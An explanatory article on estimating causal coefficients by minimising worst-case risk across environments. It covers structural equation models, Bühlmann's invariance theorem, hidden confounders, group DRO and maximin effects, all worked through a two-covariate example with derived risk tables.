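# Estimating causal effects by minimising worst-case risk across environments

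## How does a causal coefficient differ from a predictive one, and what do several environments add?

Causal estimation from several environments estimates which measured variables affect an outcome, and how strongly, without a randomised experiment. The analyst records the same variables in several settings, such as countries, hospitals or laboratory conditions, and compares how well a linear prediction rule does in each. Some methods minimise the largest error over a set of settings, while others minimise a combination of errors in which some settings have negative weight. Under the right assumptions, the coefficients of the resulting rule are the true causal effects, but under weaker assumptions the rule only predicts reasonably well when conditions change.

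In *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, Bühlmann (2018) credits the economist Trygve Haavelmo with realising in 1943 that causal relations stay the same when the circumstances around them change. He dates the reverse inference, from what stays the same to what is causal, to *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015), which he published with Jonas Peters and Nicolai Meinshausen.

Ordinary regression predicts an outcome Y from covariates X, the recorded variables that might help to predict it. The least-squares coefficients minimise the average squared prediction error, and the calculation does not depend on whether a covariate is a cause of Y, a consequence of Y, or neither. For example, ice cream sales predict crime because both rise in hot weather, but we would not expect closing ice cream stands to reduce crime (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, *Causal Inference in Statistics*, 2016).

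The difference matters whenever someone wants to intervene. Bühlmann gives the example of *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small plant often used in genetics. Biologists had measured its flowering time and the activity of 21,326 of its genes, and wanted to know how knocking out a single gene would change the flowering time. They had data only from plants with no genes knocked out. A rule that predicts flowering time well in those plants may predict it poorly in plants with a gene knocked out.

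### Structural equations and direct effects

Defining a causal coefficient requires a model of how the data arise. A structural equation model has one equation per variable, describing how the variable's direct causes and a noise term produce it. The noise term stands for everything the model leaves out. Unlike equations in ordinary algebra, these have a direction. If Y = 2X + noise is a structural equation, then changing X changes Y, but not the reverse.

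An intervention changes one or more of these equations and leaves the others unchanged. The most drastic kind, the "do-intervention", sets a variable by hand, replacing the whole right-hand side of its equation with a constant. Peters and colleagues also describe milder kinds, which only shift or rescale the noise in an equation. These are often more realistic. For example, a gene knock-out with side effects elsewhere in the genome changes many variables slightly but holds few of them at a fixed value.

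The causal coefficient β* is the list of numbers that multiply the covariates in the structural equation for Y. Each number is a direct effect, which is how much Y changes when one covariate increases by one unit and the other observed covariates stay fixed. This can be quite different from the total effect, which is how much Y changes when someone increases that covariate by one unit and lets the rest of the system respond.

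A chain of three variables shows the gap. Let T affect M, and M affect Y:

M = 2T + noise
Y = 3M + noise

The equation for Y contains M but not T, so the causal coefficient for the pair (T, M) is (0, 3). Raising T by one unit still raises M by 2 and therefore Y by 6. In the terms of Shimokawa (2025), *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression*, T has a direct effect of 0 on Y and an indirect effect of 6, the product of the coefficients along the path through M. The total effect is the sum of the two. If T also acted on Y directly with a coefficient of −1, the causal coefficient would be (−1, 3) and the total effect would be 5, so the direct and total effects would have opposite signs.

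*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives a realistic example, a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself encourages thrombosis, so its indirect effect is protective. A woman who wants to know her overall risk needs the total effect, so including pregnancy as a covariate in the regression would be a mistake. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) lists this as a standard mistake, because controlling for a variable on the path from cause to outcome blocks the effect the analyst wants to estimate.

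The direct effect is a useful target because it stays the same when other parts of the system change. Pearl notes that the direct effect of the pill is a stable biological relationship, whereas the total effect varies with marital status and anything else that changes a woman's chance of pregnancy. Similarly, in the chain, a regression of Y on T alone has a slope of 6 as long as M follows T in the usual way. If someone in another setting fixes M by hand, that slope drops to 0, but the coefficient on M is still 3. Peters and colleagues base their method on this stability. Prediction from the full set of direct causes stays the same under interventions on other variables, while prediction from indirect causes, or from only some of the direct ones, may change.

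Whether an effect is direct also depends on which variables were measured. If M had not been recorded, substituting its equation into the one for Y would give Y = 6T + noise, and the direct effect of T would be 6. The noise in this equation includes the noise of M, so any setting that disturbs M also disturbs the equation for Y.

### Environments, risk and hidden confounders

An environment is a condition, site or experiment with its own joint distribution of X and Y, and the analyst records the same variables in each one. Bühlmann's examples are ten countries, or successive blocks of time in an economic series. Environments may come from deliberate interventions, but the analyst needs to know only which environment each observation came from, not what was changed or where.

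The risk of a coefficient vector b in environment e is its expected squared prediction error there:

R_e(b) = E[(Yᵉ − b·Xᵉ)²]

"Expected" means averaged over the whole population, so the risk has no sampling error. All the calculations below are for whole populations, so more data would not change them.

Much of the theory assumes that environments differ only by additive interventions, which add a fixed or random term to the noise of some covariates and leave every equation unchanged. In *Causal Dantzig*, Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017) write the noise in environment e as η⁰ + δᵉ, where η⁰ has the same distribution in every environment, δᵉ is specific to environment e, and the two are uncorrelated. The entry of δᵉ for the outcome Y is always zero, so environments can disturb the covariates but cannot disturb Y directly.

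This set-up allows hidden confounders, which are unobserved variables that affect both the outcome and a covariate. They appear in the model as correlation between noise terms. Suppose X has variance 1 and a one-unit increase in X raises Y by one unit, but a hidden variable gives X a covariance of 0.5 with the noise of Y. The regression slope of Y on X is then 1.5, even though the regression includes only X, a true cause of Y. If another environment adds independent noise of variance 3 to X, the slope there is 1 + 0.5/4, or 1.125, while the causal coefficient is still 1.

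### An example with two covariates

The following example comes from *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024). Its causal and predictive coefficients differ even though it has no hidden confounder.

X₁ = ε₁, with variance v
Y = X₁ + ε_Y, with ε_Y of variance 1
X₂ = Y + ε₂, with ε₂ of variance v

The three noise terms are independent and Gaussian with mean zero. For example, X₁ could be exposure to a pollutant, Y the severity of an illness and X₂ a noisy symptom score. Only X₁ appears in the equation for Y, so the causal coefficient is (1, 0).

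To find the risk of an arbitrary vector b = (b₁, b₂), substitute the equations into the prediction error:

Y − b₁X₁ − b₂X₂ = (1 − b₁ − b₂)X₁ + (1 − b₂)ε_Y − b₂ε₂

The three terms on the right are independent, so the expected square is the sum of their variances:

R_v(b) = (1 − b₂)² + v[(1 − b₁ − b₂)² + b₂²]

The least-squares vector minimises this. For any b₂, the best choice of b₁ is 1 − b₂, which removes the first square in the brackets. What remains is (1 − b₂)² + v·b₂², and setting its derivative to zero gives b₂ = 1/(1 + v). The least-squares vector is therefore

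(v/(1 + v), 1/(1 + v))

with risk v/(1 + v). At v = 1 that means coefficients (0.5, 0.5) and a risk of 0.5. At v = 4 it means (0.8, 0.2) and a risk of 0.8. The causal coefficient has a risk of 1 in either case, the variance of ε_Y, so least squares always predicts better.

Least squares gives weight to the symptom score X₂ because the score carries information about ε_Y, which X₁ does not. The difference X₂ − X₁ equals ε_Y + ε₂, and the best linear guess of ε_Y from that sum is the sum divided by 1 + v. Adding this guess to X₁ gives exactly the least-squares prediction. A noisier score deserves less weight, which is why the second coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The causal coefficient would be the wrong tool for a clinic that wants to estimate severity in patients from the same population, because using it would discard a useful symptom.

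Now suppose someone sets X₂ by hand. At v = 1, forcing the symptom score to 10 instead of 0 raises the least-squares prediction by 5 but doesn't change the illness, because X₂ is not in its equation. The expected squared error of the least-squares rule rises from 0.5 before the intervention to 26.25 when the score is forced to 10, while that of the causal coefficient stays at 1. The least-squares error grows without limit as the forced value increases, which is the basic idea behind the result that the causal coefficient is the best choice in the worst case.

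The coefficient on X₁ is also wrong, which is easier to miss because X₁ does cause Y. Its effect is 1, but at v = 1 the regression puts it at 0.5. Shimokawa derives a formula for this kind of bias. In this example, the bias in the coefficient on X₁ equals minus the bias in the coefficient on X₂, times the total effect of X₁ on X₂. The coefficient on X₂ should be 0 but is 1/(1 + v), and the total effect of X₁ on X₂ is 1, so the coefficient on X₁ is too low by 1/(1 + v). Cinelli and colleagues class any effect of the outcome as a "bad control" for this reason. They allow one exception, which is that if X₁ had no effect on Y, including X₂ would not make it appear to have one.

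The regression still predicts Y correctly on average after an intervention on X₁. If X₁ is set to 10 and the other variables respond as usual, Y and X₂ both average 10, and the regression's average prediction is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. But it would be a mistake to read 0.5 as the effect of exposure.

Measurement error, like using effects of the outcome as predictors, can make the predictive coefficient differ from the causal one. In an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, Y = 2X + noise, but the analyst sees X only with measurement error. If the error has the same variance as X, the regression slope is 1, which is correct for predicting Y from the flawed measurement but is half the true effect of changing X.

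### What the second environment adds

With data from v = 1 alone, no amount of care would reveal that X₂ is an effect of Y. Consider a rival model in which the symptom score is a cause of the illness:

X₂ = X₁ + noise of variance 2
Y = 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ + noise of variance 0.5

If X₁ stays as it was and all the noise is independent and Gaussian, this model gives exactly the same joint distribution of X₁, X₂ and Y as the original one at v = 1. No observation made without intervening could therefore distinguish the two models, even though they give different predictions for what would happen if someone forced X₂ to 10.

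Data from a second environment with v = 4 can distinguish the two models. In the original model, the change is an additive intervention that adds independent noise of variance 3 to each covariate and leaves the equation for Y unchanged. To fit the new data, the rival model would need an outcome equation with coefficients (0.8, 0.2) and noise variance 0.8, instead of (0.5, 0.5) and 0.5. If we assume that the equation for Y is the same in both environments, we can therefore rule out the rival. Without that assumption, the rival could still be correct, because the illness might work differently in the second environment.

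Pooling the two datasets wastes this information. With equal numbers from each, the average risk is the risk formula with v = 2.5, and least squares gives (5/7, 2/7), a compromise between the two separate answers that is no closer to (1, 0) than the better of them. The separate risks are more telling:

| Coefficients (b₁, b₂) | Risk at v = 1 | Risk at v = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), no covariates | 2 | 5 |
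| (0.5, 0.5), least squares at v = 1 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| (0.8, 0.2), least squares at v = 4 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| (5/7, 2/7), least squares on pooled data | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| (1, 0), causal | 1 | 1 |

The causal coefficient has a higher risk than the vector (0.8, 0.2) in both environments, so we cannot identify it by looking for the lowest error in the available data. Its distinguishing feature is that its risk is the same in both environments.

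This depends on the noise of Y having the same variance in every environment. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar example in which that variance also changes, from 10 in one environment to 20 in the other. The causal coefficient is again (1, 0), but its risk doubles.

With the noise of Y fixed, as it is here, the pattern in the table is no accident of the rows chosen. Going from v = 1 to v = 4 changes the risk of b by

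R₄(b) − R₁(b) = 3[(1 − b₁ − b₂)² + b₂²]

A sum of two squares is zero only if both squares are zero, which requires b₂ = 0 and then b₁ = 1. The causal coefficient has a risk of 1 in both environments, and every other vector has a higher risk in the second than in the first.

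## Why is the causal coefficient the best choice against arbitrarily strong interventions?

As v increases beyond 4 in the running example, the risk of the causal coefficient (1, 0) stays at 1, while the risk of every other vector grows without limit. A general theorem extends this result to any linear structural equation for Y.

### The theorem and its proof

Bühlmann states the theorem for the set F of all environments that meet two conditions. The environment must not act directly on Y, and it must not change the mechanism by which the covariates produce Y. Anything else may happen to the covariates. Over this set, the vector with the smallest worst-case risk is the causal coefficient:

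argmin_b max_{e in F} R_e(b) = β*

Here "argmin" means the vector b that makes the expression after it as small as possible.

For the proof, write the equation for Y as Y = β*·X + ε_Y, where the noise has mean zero and the same variance σ² in every environment. The prediction error of any vector b is then

Y − b·X = (β* − b)·X + ε_Y

1. If b = β*, the error is just ε_Y. The risk is σ² in every environment, so the worst-case risk is also σ².
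2. If b differs from β*, the difference d = β* − b has at least one non-zero entry. Suppose someone sets the covariates by hand to t·d, for some number t. This environment belongs to F, because it replaces the equations for the covariates and leaves the one for Y alone. The error becomes t‖d‖² + ε_Y, where ‖d‖² is the sum of the squared entries of d, and the risk is t²‖d‖⁴ + σ². It grows without limit as t grows.
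3. The causal coefficient therefore has a finite worst-case risk and every other vector has an infinite one, so β* is the only minimiser.

The proof doesn't assume that ε_Y was independent of the covariates before the intervention, so it also works with hidden confounders.

In the running example, the least-squares vector at v = 1 is (0.5, 0.5), so d = (0.5, −0.5). With t = 20, the intervention sets exposure to 10 and the symptom score to −10. The least-squares rule then predicts a severity of 0, while the true severity averages 10, and the risk is 101.

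Few real interventions control every covariate at once, and a gene knock-out targets only one. But intervening on one covariate at a time is enough to single out the causal coefficient, as long as the system has no feedback loops. Setting the symptom score to t adds b₂²t² to the risk, which stays bounded as t grows only if b₂ = 0. Setting exposure to t and letting the other variables respond moves both Y and the score by t on average. This adds (1 − b₁ − b₂)²t² to the risk, which stays bounded only if b₁ + b₂ = 1. Only the causal coefficient, (1, 0), satisfies both conditions.

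### From Haavelmo's planner to the worst case

Step 1 of the proof is the old part. Bjerkholt (2010), in *The “Meteorological” and the “Engineering” Type of Econometric Inference*, sets out the equations of Haavelmo's 1943 paper, which begins with two variables that affect each other:

Y = aX + ε₁
X = cY + ε₂

With independent noise terms of variance σ₁² and σ₂², the regression slope of Y on X is

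(cσ₁² + aσ₂²) / (c²σ₁² + σ₂²)

This is generally not a. With a = 1, c = 0.5 and equal variances, for example, the slope is 1.2. (If σ₂² is 99 times σ₁², it is 1.0025, so strong disturbances to X bring even ordinary regression close to the structural coefficient.)

Haavelmo then turned to a small model of an economy in which consumption depends on national income, and income is the sum of consumption and investment. A regression of consumption on income again fails to recover the structural equation. But if the government adjusts public spending to hold income at a chosen level, the structural equation gives the correct expected consumption at that level. Haavelmo said that an econometrician who can only observe the economy, like an astronomer, needs "equations of prediction", while a planner needs "equations of theory".

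Haavelmo's planner had a particular policy in mind. Later work considered the worst case over many possible changes. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) proved a version of the theorem for predicting in a new environment from which the analyst has no data. They start from an invariant set, a subset of the covariates for which the distribution of Y given those covariates is the same in every environment. They show that the best predictor based on an invariant set minimises the worst-case risk over all distributions that share the invariance.

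Their proof does not rely on extreme values. For any such distribution, it constructs a second one in which the covariates outside the invariant set keep their joint distribution but are independent of everything else. Those covariates don't help predict Y in the second distribution, so no rule that uses them can beat the best rule based on the invariant set alone. That rule has the same risk in both distributions, so every other rule's worst-case risk is at least as high.

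In the running example, this amounts to shuffling the symptom scores among the patients. At v = 1 the scores still have a variance of 3, but the risk of b becomes 1 + (1 − b₁)² + 3b₂². The risk of least squares rises from 0.5 to 2, while the risk of the causal coefficient stays at 1, even though no patient has an unusual score.

The result is weaker than the theorem above in two ways. First, it shows that the invariant predictor is a minimiser, but not that it is the only one. Second, an invariant set need not be the set of causes. The direct causes of Y form an invariant set as long as nobody intervenes on Y, but a larger set that includes effects of Y may also be invariant if no environment changes how those effects arise. The optimal predictor for that family of environments would then use the effects too.

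In 2018, Meinshausen (in *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View*) and Bühlmann (in a lecture) placed the result within distributional robustness, the study of predictors that minimise worst-case risk over a class of distributions. Bühlmann explains that this class is usually a ball containing every distribution within a chosen distance of the training data. In the causal version, interventions on the covariates define the class, so it can include distributions very far from the training data, but only those that such interventions could produce.

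### How strong the interventions have to be

Suppose we know that v will never exceed some limit v_max. For a fixed b, the risk R_v(b) never falls as v rises, so the worst case is always v = v_max. The vector with the smallest worst-case risk is then simply the least-squares vector for that environment:

b₁ = v_max/(1 + v_max), b₂ = 1/(1 + v_max)

| v_max | Vector with the smallest worst-case risk | Its worst-case risk | Worst-case risk of (1, 0) |
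|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 1 |
| 4 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.80 | 1 |
| 9 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.90 | 1 |
| 99 | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.99 | 1 |

The coefficients that minimise worst-case risk approach the causal ones only as v_max grows without bound. To bring them within 0.01 of the truth, v_max must be 99, which makes the noise's standard deviation about ten times what it is at v = 1. Each further decimal place of accuracy requires ten times as much variance.

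The direction of the disturbance matters as well as its size. Let the noise in exposure and the noise in the symptom score have separate variances, v₁ and v₂. The risk is then

(1 − b₂)² + v₁(1 − b₁ − b₂)² + v₂b₂²

and the same reasoning gives b₂ = 1/(1 + largest v₂) and b₁ = 1 − b₂. The limit on v₁ has dropped out. If the environments disturb only exposure and v₂ stays at 1, the minimiser is (0.5, 0.5) however violent the disturbance becomes. This is a case of the larger invariant set described above, because the distribution of Y given both covariates never changes.

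### Hidden confounders

So far there are two routes to the causal coefficient. One is to shift the covariates by ever larger amounts, and the other is to cut their connection with the noise of Y. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, analyse both in a model where hidden variables may affect Y and the covariates. Write ξ for everything in the equation for Y other than the covariates, including the contribution of the hidden variables. With d = β* − b as before, the risk is

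R_e(b) = E[(d·X)²] + Var(ξ) + 2E[ξ(d·X)]

The middle term is the risk of the causal coefficient and is the same in every environment. The first term is never negative. A vector can therefore have lower risk than the causal coefficient only through the last term, which requires a correlation between the covariates and ξ. Such a correlation arises, for example, when a covariate is an effect of Y, as the symptom score is.

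Christiansen and colleagues call an intervention confounding-removing if it makes the covariates independent of the hidden variables, as a randomised trial does. Such an intervention sets the last term to zero, so no vector has a risk below Var(ξ) in that environment. The causal coefficient has a risk of exactly Var(ξ) in every environment. It therefore minimises the worst-case risk if the set of possible environments includes even one confounding-removing intervention, of any size.

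In the confounded example from the previous section, X has variance 1 and a true effect of 1, but a hidden variable raises the regression slope to 1.5. If ξ also has variance 1, the slope of 1.5 has a risk of 0.75 in the original population, and the causal coefficient has a risk of 1. If someone instead assigns X at random with the same variance, the risk for the slope of 1.5 rises to 1.25, while the risk for the causal coefficient stays at 1.

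Additive interventions leave the hidden variable's influence on X in place, so they must be strong for the causal coefficient to be the best choice. Christiansen and colleagues prove that it is the unique minimiser of worst-case risk among linear rules if the interventions create unbounded variation in every weighted combination of the covariates, not just in each covariate separately. In the running example, disturbing only exposure makes both covariates vary enormously, but their difference X₂ − X₁ keeps a variance of 2, so the condition fails.

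The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. If v₁ stays at 1 and only v₂ grows without limit, exposure never varies more than usual, but the minimiser still approaches (1, 0).

With weaker interventions the minimiser may not be causal, but it can't be arbitrarily far away. Suppose b has a worst-case risk no higher than that of the causal coefficient. Its risk is then at most Var(ξ) in every environment, and the formula above gives

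E[(d·X)²] ≤ −2E[ξ(d·X)] ≤ 2√(E[(d·X)²] · Var(ξ))

where the second step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits how large the average product of two variables can be. Dividing by the square root of E[(d·X)²] and squaring leaves

E[(d·X)²] ≤ 4Var(ξ)

In the linear case, the bound of Christiansen and colleagues limits how far the predictions of b can lie from the causal predictions. If the covariates barely vary, b itself may still be far from the causal coefficient.

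For a single covariate whose average square is s, the bound puts b within 2√(Var(ξ)/s) of the causal coefficient. This gap shrinks to zero as s grows, so under unbounded interventions the causal coefficient is the only candidate left. The bound is loose, though. In the confounded example, it guarantees an error of at most 0.01 only once s reaches 40,000, but the minimiser's actual error is 0.5/s, which falls to 0.01 at s = 50.

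Jakobsen's doctoral thesis, *Causality and Generalizability* (2021), which includes the Christiansen paper as a chapter, connects this to K-class estimators, an older tool from econometrics. These estimators require exogenous variables, which influence the covariates but are unaffected by the hidden variables. They minimise a weighted combination of the ordinary squared error and the part of the error that the exogenous variables can predict. Jakobsen shows that they also minimise the worst-case risk over interventions of limited strength on the exogenous variables. Putting all the weight on the second term gives two-stage least squares, a standard estimator of causal effects. The weight has much the same role as v_max in the running example.

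### Curved relationships

The argument about confounding-removing interventions doesn't depend on linearity. If Y = f(X) + ξ for a curved function f, the risk of f is still Var(ξ) in every environment. The difficulty is learning f, because data with exposures between 0 and 10 can at best show its shape over that range. Beyond 10, severity might level off or rise steeply. A linear model avoids this problem only by assuming that the same slope continues outside the data.

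Suppose f could be any continuous function and the interventions push X into a region where there are no data. Christiansen and colleagues prove that for any prediction rule, there is a model that fits the observed data perfectly but in which the rule's worst-case risk exceeds the best achievable by as much as one likes. This is true even if f is known exactly within the observed range.

A limit on how steep f can be gives a partial remedy. Let K be the steepest slope allowed, and let δ be the greatest distance from the observed range that an intervention can reach. If at least one intervention removes confounding, any rule that matches f within the range and respects the slope limit has a worst-case risk within

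4δ²K² + 4δK√Var(ξ)

of the best possible. With K = 1 and Var(ξ) = 1, the excess is at most 0.44 for δ = 0.1, but the bound has already reached 8 for δ = 1. For larger distances, the authors propose a method called NILE, which assumes that f continues in a straight line beyond the observed range. The data cannot confirm that assumption.

The linear theorem warrants caution because it relies on very strong interventions to single out β*. These interventions move the covariates furthest from the observed data, where a linear equation is least likely to be accurate. For example, an equation that is accurate at ordinary pollution levels may fail at ten times those levels.

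### The price of protection

The causal coefficient predicts poorly when conditions change little. Someone confident that v will stay below 4 should predict with (0.8, 0.2) instead.

If the assumed limit v_max is too low, the vector designed for it can do worse than the causal coefficient. That vector has the lower risk only until v reaches 2v_max + 1. For (0.8, 0.2), the two risks are equal at v = 9, and at v = 99 the vector's risk is 4.6. Christiansen and colleagues show more generally that a rule that minimises the worst-case risk over some set of interventions never has a higher worst-case risk than the causal rule on any part of that set, but may do worse on interventions outside it. In the example, the causal coefficient's risk is never more than 1 above the best achievable for a given v, whereas for every other vector this gap can grow without bound.

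Using only the causes of Y can also lower the average risk, not just the worst-case risk. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues consider a variable that Y affects with a strength that varies at random across environments. If the strength averages zero, the invariant rule's average risk in new environments is no higher than that of a regression on the pooled data. If the average isn't zero, the invariant rule is guaranteed a lower average risk only when the strength varies enough. On a real dataset about schools, their method for finding an invariant set did no better or worse than pooling. They suspect that the groups in the data were too similar.

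### Why this is not yet an estimator

The maximum in the theorem covers environments that nobody has observed. In one of Bühlmann's examples, the analyst has data from ten countries, and F also includes every other country in the world. We can calculate the risk of b in the ten countries but not in the others, so we can't carry out the theorem's minimisation.

We also can't work out the missing risks without already knowing the equation for Y. The theorem applies equally to the rival model from the previous section, which fits the data at v = 1 just as well but makes the symptom score a cause of the illness. In that model, the best vector over all interventions that leave the equation for Y unchanged is (0.5, 0.5), with a constant risk of 0.5. The same data are therefore compatible with two sets of possible environments, each with a different best vector, and we can't use the theorem to choose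 between them.

Some further assumption has to connect the observed environments to the unobserved ones. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues assume that the invariance found in the training environments also holds in the new one. They stress that no training data can test this, and they doubt that anyone could prove much about new environments without a similar assumption.

Even knowing the causal coefficient may not be enough to find the best predictor. In an example from Christiansen and colleagues, a hidden variable affects both X and Y, and the interventions set X to a multiple of that variable. The hidden variable's scale can't be determined from the data, so the same intervention could move X slightly or enormously. Every coefficient other than the causal one has a worst-case risk arbitrarily far above the best achievable in some model that fits the data. The causal coefficient avoids this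 in all of these models, but it isn't optimal in them, because a rule that exploited the hidden variable would predict better if its scale were known.

Invariance-based methods can find the robust solution when the training environments differ enough in the right ways, but Kostin, Gnecco and Yang write that real data rarely meet these conditions. The obvious alternative is to minimise the largest risk among the observed environments, which gives (0.8, 0.2) for the data from v = 1 and v = 4.

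## Why is the worst case over the observed environments not enough?

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the largest risk among the observed environments:

min_b max_e R_e(b)

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, present minimising the worst-group risk as protection against every mixture of the groups in the training data. The risk of a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' risks, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Guarding against all mixtures is therefore the same as guarding against the worst single group. The analyst needs group labels for the training data, but not for making predictions.

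In the running example, group DRO returns (0.8, 0.2), the least-squares vector for v = 4, because the risk in that environment is at least as high as in the other for every vector. The method has worked as intended, since no other vector has a lower worst-case risk over the two environments, but it doesn't solve a causal problem.

### Why group DRO is a reweighted regression

Arjovsky and colleagues prove, in three steps, a general result about this kind of method. The method can subtract a constant r_e, called a baseline, from the risk in each environment, and then minimises the largest value of R_e(b) − r_e. Setting every baseline to zero gives group DRO.

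1. Introduce an extra variable M and restate the problem as minimising M, subject to R_e(b) − r_e ≤ M for every observed environment.
2. At the solution there are multipliers λ_e ≥ 0, one per environment, for which the derivatives of M + Σ λ_e(R_e(b) − r_e − M) with respect to M and b are both zero.
3. The derivative with respect to M gives Σ λ_e = 1. The derivative with respect to b gives Σ λ_e ∇R_e(b) = 0, where ∇R_e is the vector of derivatives of the risk. The baselines are constants, so they have dropped out.

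The solution is therefore a stationary point of a weighted average of the observed risks, with no negative weights. Step 2 requires the risks to be differentiable at the solution and the constraints to satisfy a regularity condition. Linear prediction with squared error meets both requirements. The risks are also convex in that case, so the stationary point minimises the weighted average, and the method amounts to least squares on reweighted pooled data.

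In the running example, let w be the weight on v = 4 and 1 − w the weight on v = 1. The risk formula is linear in v, so the weighted average of the two risks is exactly the risk in a single environment with

v̄ = 1 + 3w

As w goes from 0 to 1, v̄ goes from 1 to 4, and the coefficient on the symptom score, 1/(1 + v̄), goes from 0.5 to 0.2. Equal weights give v̄ = 2.5 and the pooled answer, (0.714, 0.286). Group DRO puts all the weight on v = 4, which gives a coefficient of 0.2. No w between 0 and 1 gives a smaller one, and neither more data from the same two environments nor a third environment with v = 2 would change that. A smaller coefficient requires a v̄ above 4, which means giving v = 1 a negative weight.

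The obstacle is not peculiar to this example. As before, let ξ be everything in the equation for Y other than the covariates. Let G be the weighted average of the matrices E[XXᵀ] across environments, and let c be the weighted average of the vectors E[Xξ]. Provided G is invertible, the reweighted regression gives

b = β* + G⁻¹c

Additive interventions add noise that is uncorrelated with ξ, so E[Xξ] is the same in every environment, and any weighted average of it across environments is that same vector. Group DRO can therefore return β* only if E[Xξ] is zero, and then ordinary regression in any single environment would also return β*. In the example, E[Xξ] is (0, 1) because the symptom score contains the noise of Y.

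The result is weaker for neural networks, because their risks are not convex and a stationary point need not be a minimum. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points in which group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while minimising any weighted average leads to a worst-case loss of 1. In *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, Słowik and Bottou (2021) doubt that this matters much in practice, because the efficient algorithms for group DRO work by adjusting the weights and fail to find such solutions.

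### What a baseline changes

Baselines are used because a noisy environment can dominate the maximum risk. Słowik and Bottou give the example of images from bad cameras. The error on those images is high whatever the model does, so group DRO optimises for them alone and may lose much accuracy elsewhere for a small gain on them.

Noise can also push group DRO away from the causal coefficient. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the noise variance of Y doubles between environments and the causal coefficient on X₂ is zero. Least squares estimates this coefficient as 0.909 in the first environment, 0.952 in the second, and 0.938 when the two are pooled. The second environment has the higher risk, so group DRO returns 0.952, the estimate furthest from zero.

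A natural baseline r_e is the lowest risk that any vector can achieve in environment e. The difference R_e(b) − r_e is the regret, the extra risk from using one common rule instead of a rule fitted to that environment. In the running example the baselines are 0.5 and 0.8. Among vectors of the form (1 − b₂, b₂), which include every reweighted regression, the regrets are 2(b₂ − 0.5)² at v = 1 and 5(b₂ − 0.2)² at v = 4. The maximum regret is smallest where the two are equal, at b₂ = 1/√10, or about 0.316, which is further from zero than the pooled answer.

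Another possible baseline r_e is the variance of Y in each environment, which is 2 at v = 1 and 5 at v = 4. Minimising the largest R_e(b) − r_e then means maximising the smallest explained variance. The least-squares vector at v = 1, (0.5, 0.5), explains 1.5 there and 3.75 at v = 4. No vector explains more than 1.5 at v = 1, so (0.5, 0.5) is the solution.

| Quantity minimised | Weight on v = 4 | Coefficients | Risk at v = 1 | Risk at v = 4 |
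|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest risk (group DRO) | 1 | (0.80, 0.20) | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Average risk (pooling) | 0.5 | (0.71, 0.29) | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Largest regret | 0.39 | (0.68, 0.32) | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Largest risk minus variance of Y | 0 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.50 | 1.25 |

With a single environment, all four rows would be the same. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) makes this point for squared error, regret and explained variance, which give the same model when there is one source of data but different models when there are several.

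Słowik and Bottou also prove a converse, that any minimiser of a weighted average of risks solves the worst-case problem when the baselines are its own risks in each environment. Choosing baselines is therefore another way of choosing non-negative weights. Even knowing the true noise variance of Y wouldn't help here, because it is 1 in both environments and subtracting 1 from both risks gives group DRO again.

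Regret is still a sensible criterion when one system has to serve several populations that differ in difficulty. Słowik and Bottou advise fitting a separate model to each population first. If even those models perform unacceptably, a common model of the same kind will too.

### Maximin effects

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, introduced the explained-variance version for data in which the regression coefficients vary between groups but the distribution of the covariates does not. They call the solution the maximin effect. They show that, of all the weighted averages of the groups' coefficient vectors with non-negative weights, it is the one closest to the origin, where distance is the size of the resulting predictions. If the origin is one of these averages, the maximin effect is zero.

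In one of their examples, two independent covariates have coefficients (1, η), where η varies uniformly between −4 and 6. Pooling gives (1, 1), which predicts badly whenever η is negative. The maximin effect is (1, 0), which keeps the coefficient that all groups share and sets to zero the one whose sign changes.

This caution can help in forecasting. Meinshausen and Bühlmann predicted the next minute's change in the euro–dollar exchange rate from the previous five minutes of data on twelve financial instruments. Least squares fitted the early part of the training period well but did much worse on later data, even though it had over half a million training observations for 60 coefficients. The maximin estimator, with the training data split into three consecutive blocks, performed about as well on the test data as on the training data.

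*Transfer Learning with Multi-source Data* (Guo, 2020) extends the idea to covariates whose distribution changes. The analyst fixes a target population's covariate distribution and combines the groups' coefficients for it. In the running example, the candidates are the weighted averages of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.2). If the target has noise variance v, their predictions have variance v + b₂²(1 + v), which is smallest at b₂ = 0.2. Guo's version therefore gives (0.8, 0.2), whereas maximising the smallest explained variance in the original environments gave (0.5, 0.5).

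Guo also showed that the uncertainty of a maximin effect is hard to calculate. The estimated weights can't fall below zero, and they become unstable when the groups have similar coefficients. Either problem can keep the estimate from following a normal distribution, and the usual confidence intervals then contain the true value too rarely. To correct this, Guo draws many plausible sets of weights, computes an interval for each and takes the union. He applied this method to yeast colonies grown in different media, where the gene KRE33 had a stable effect on growth.

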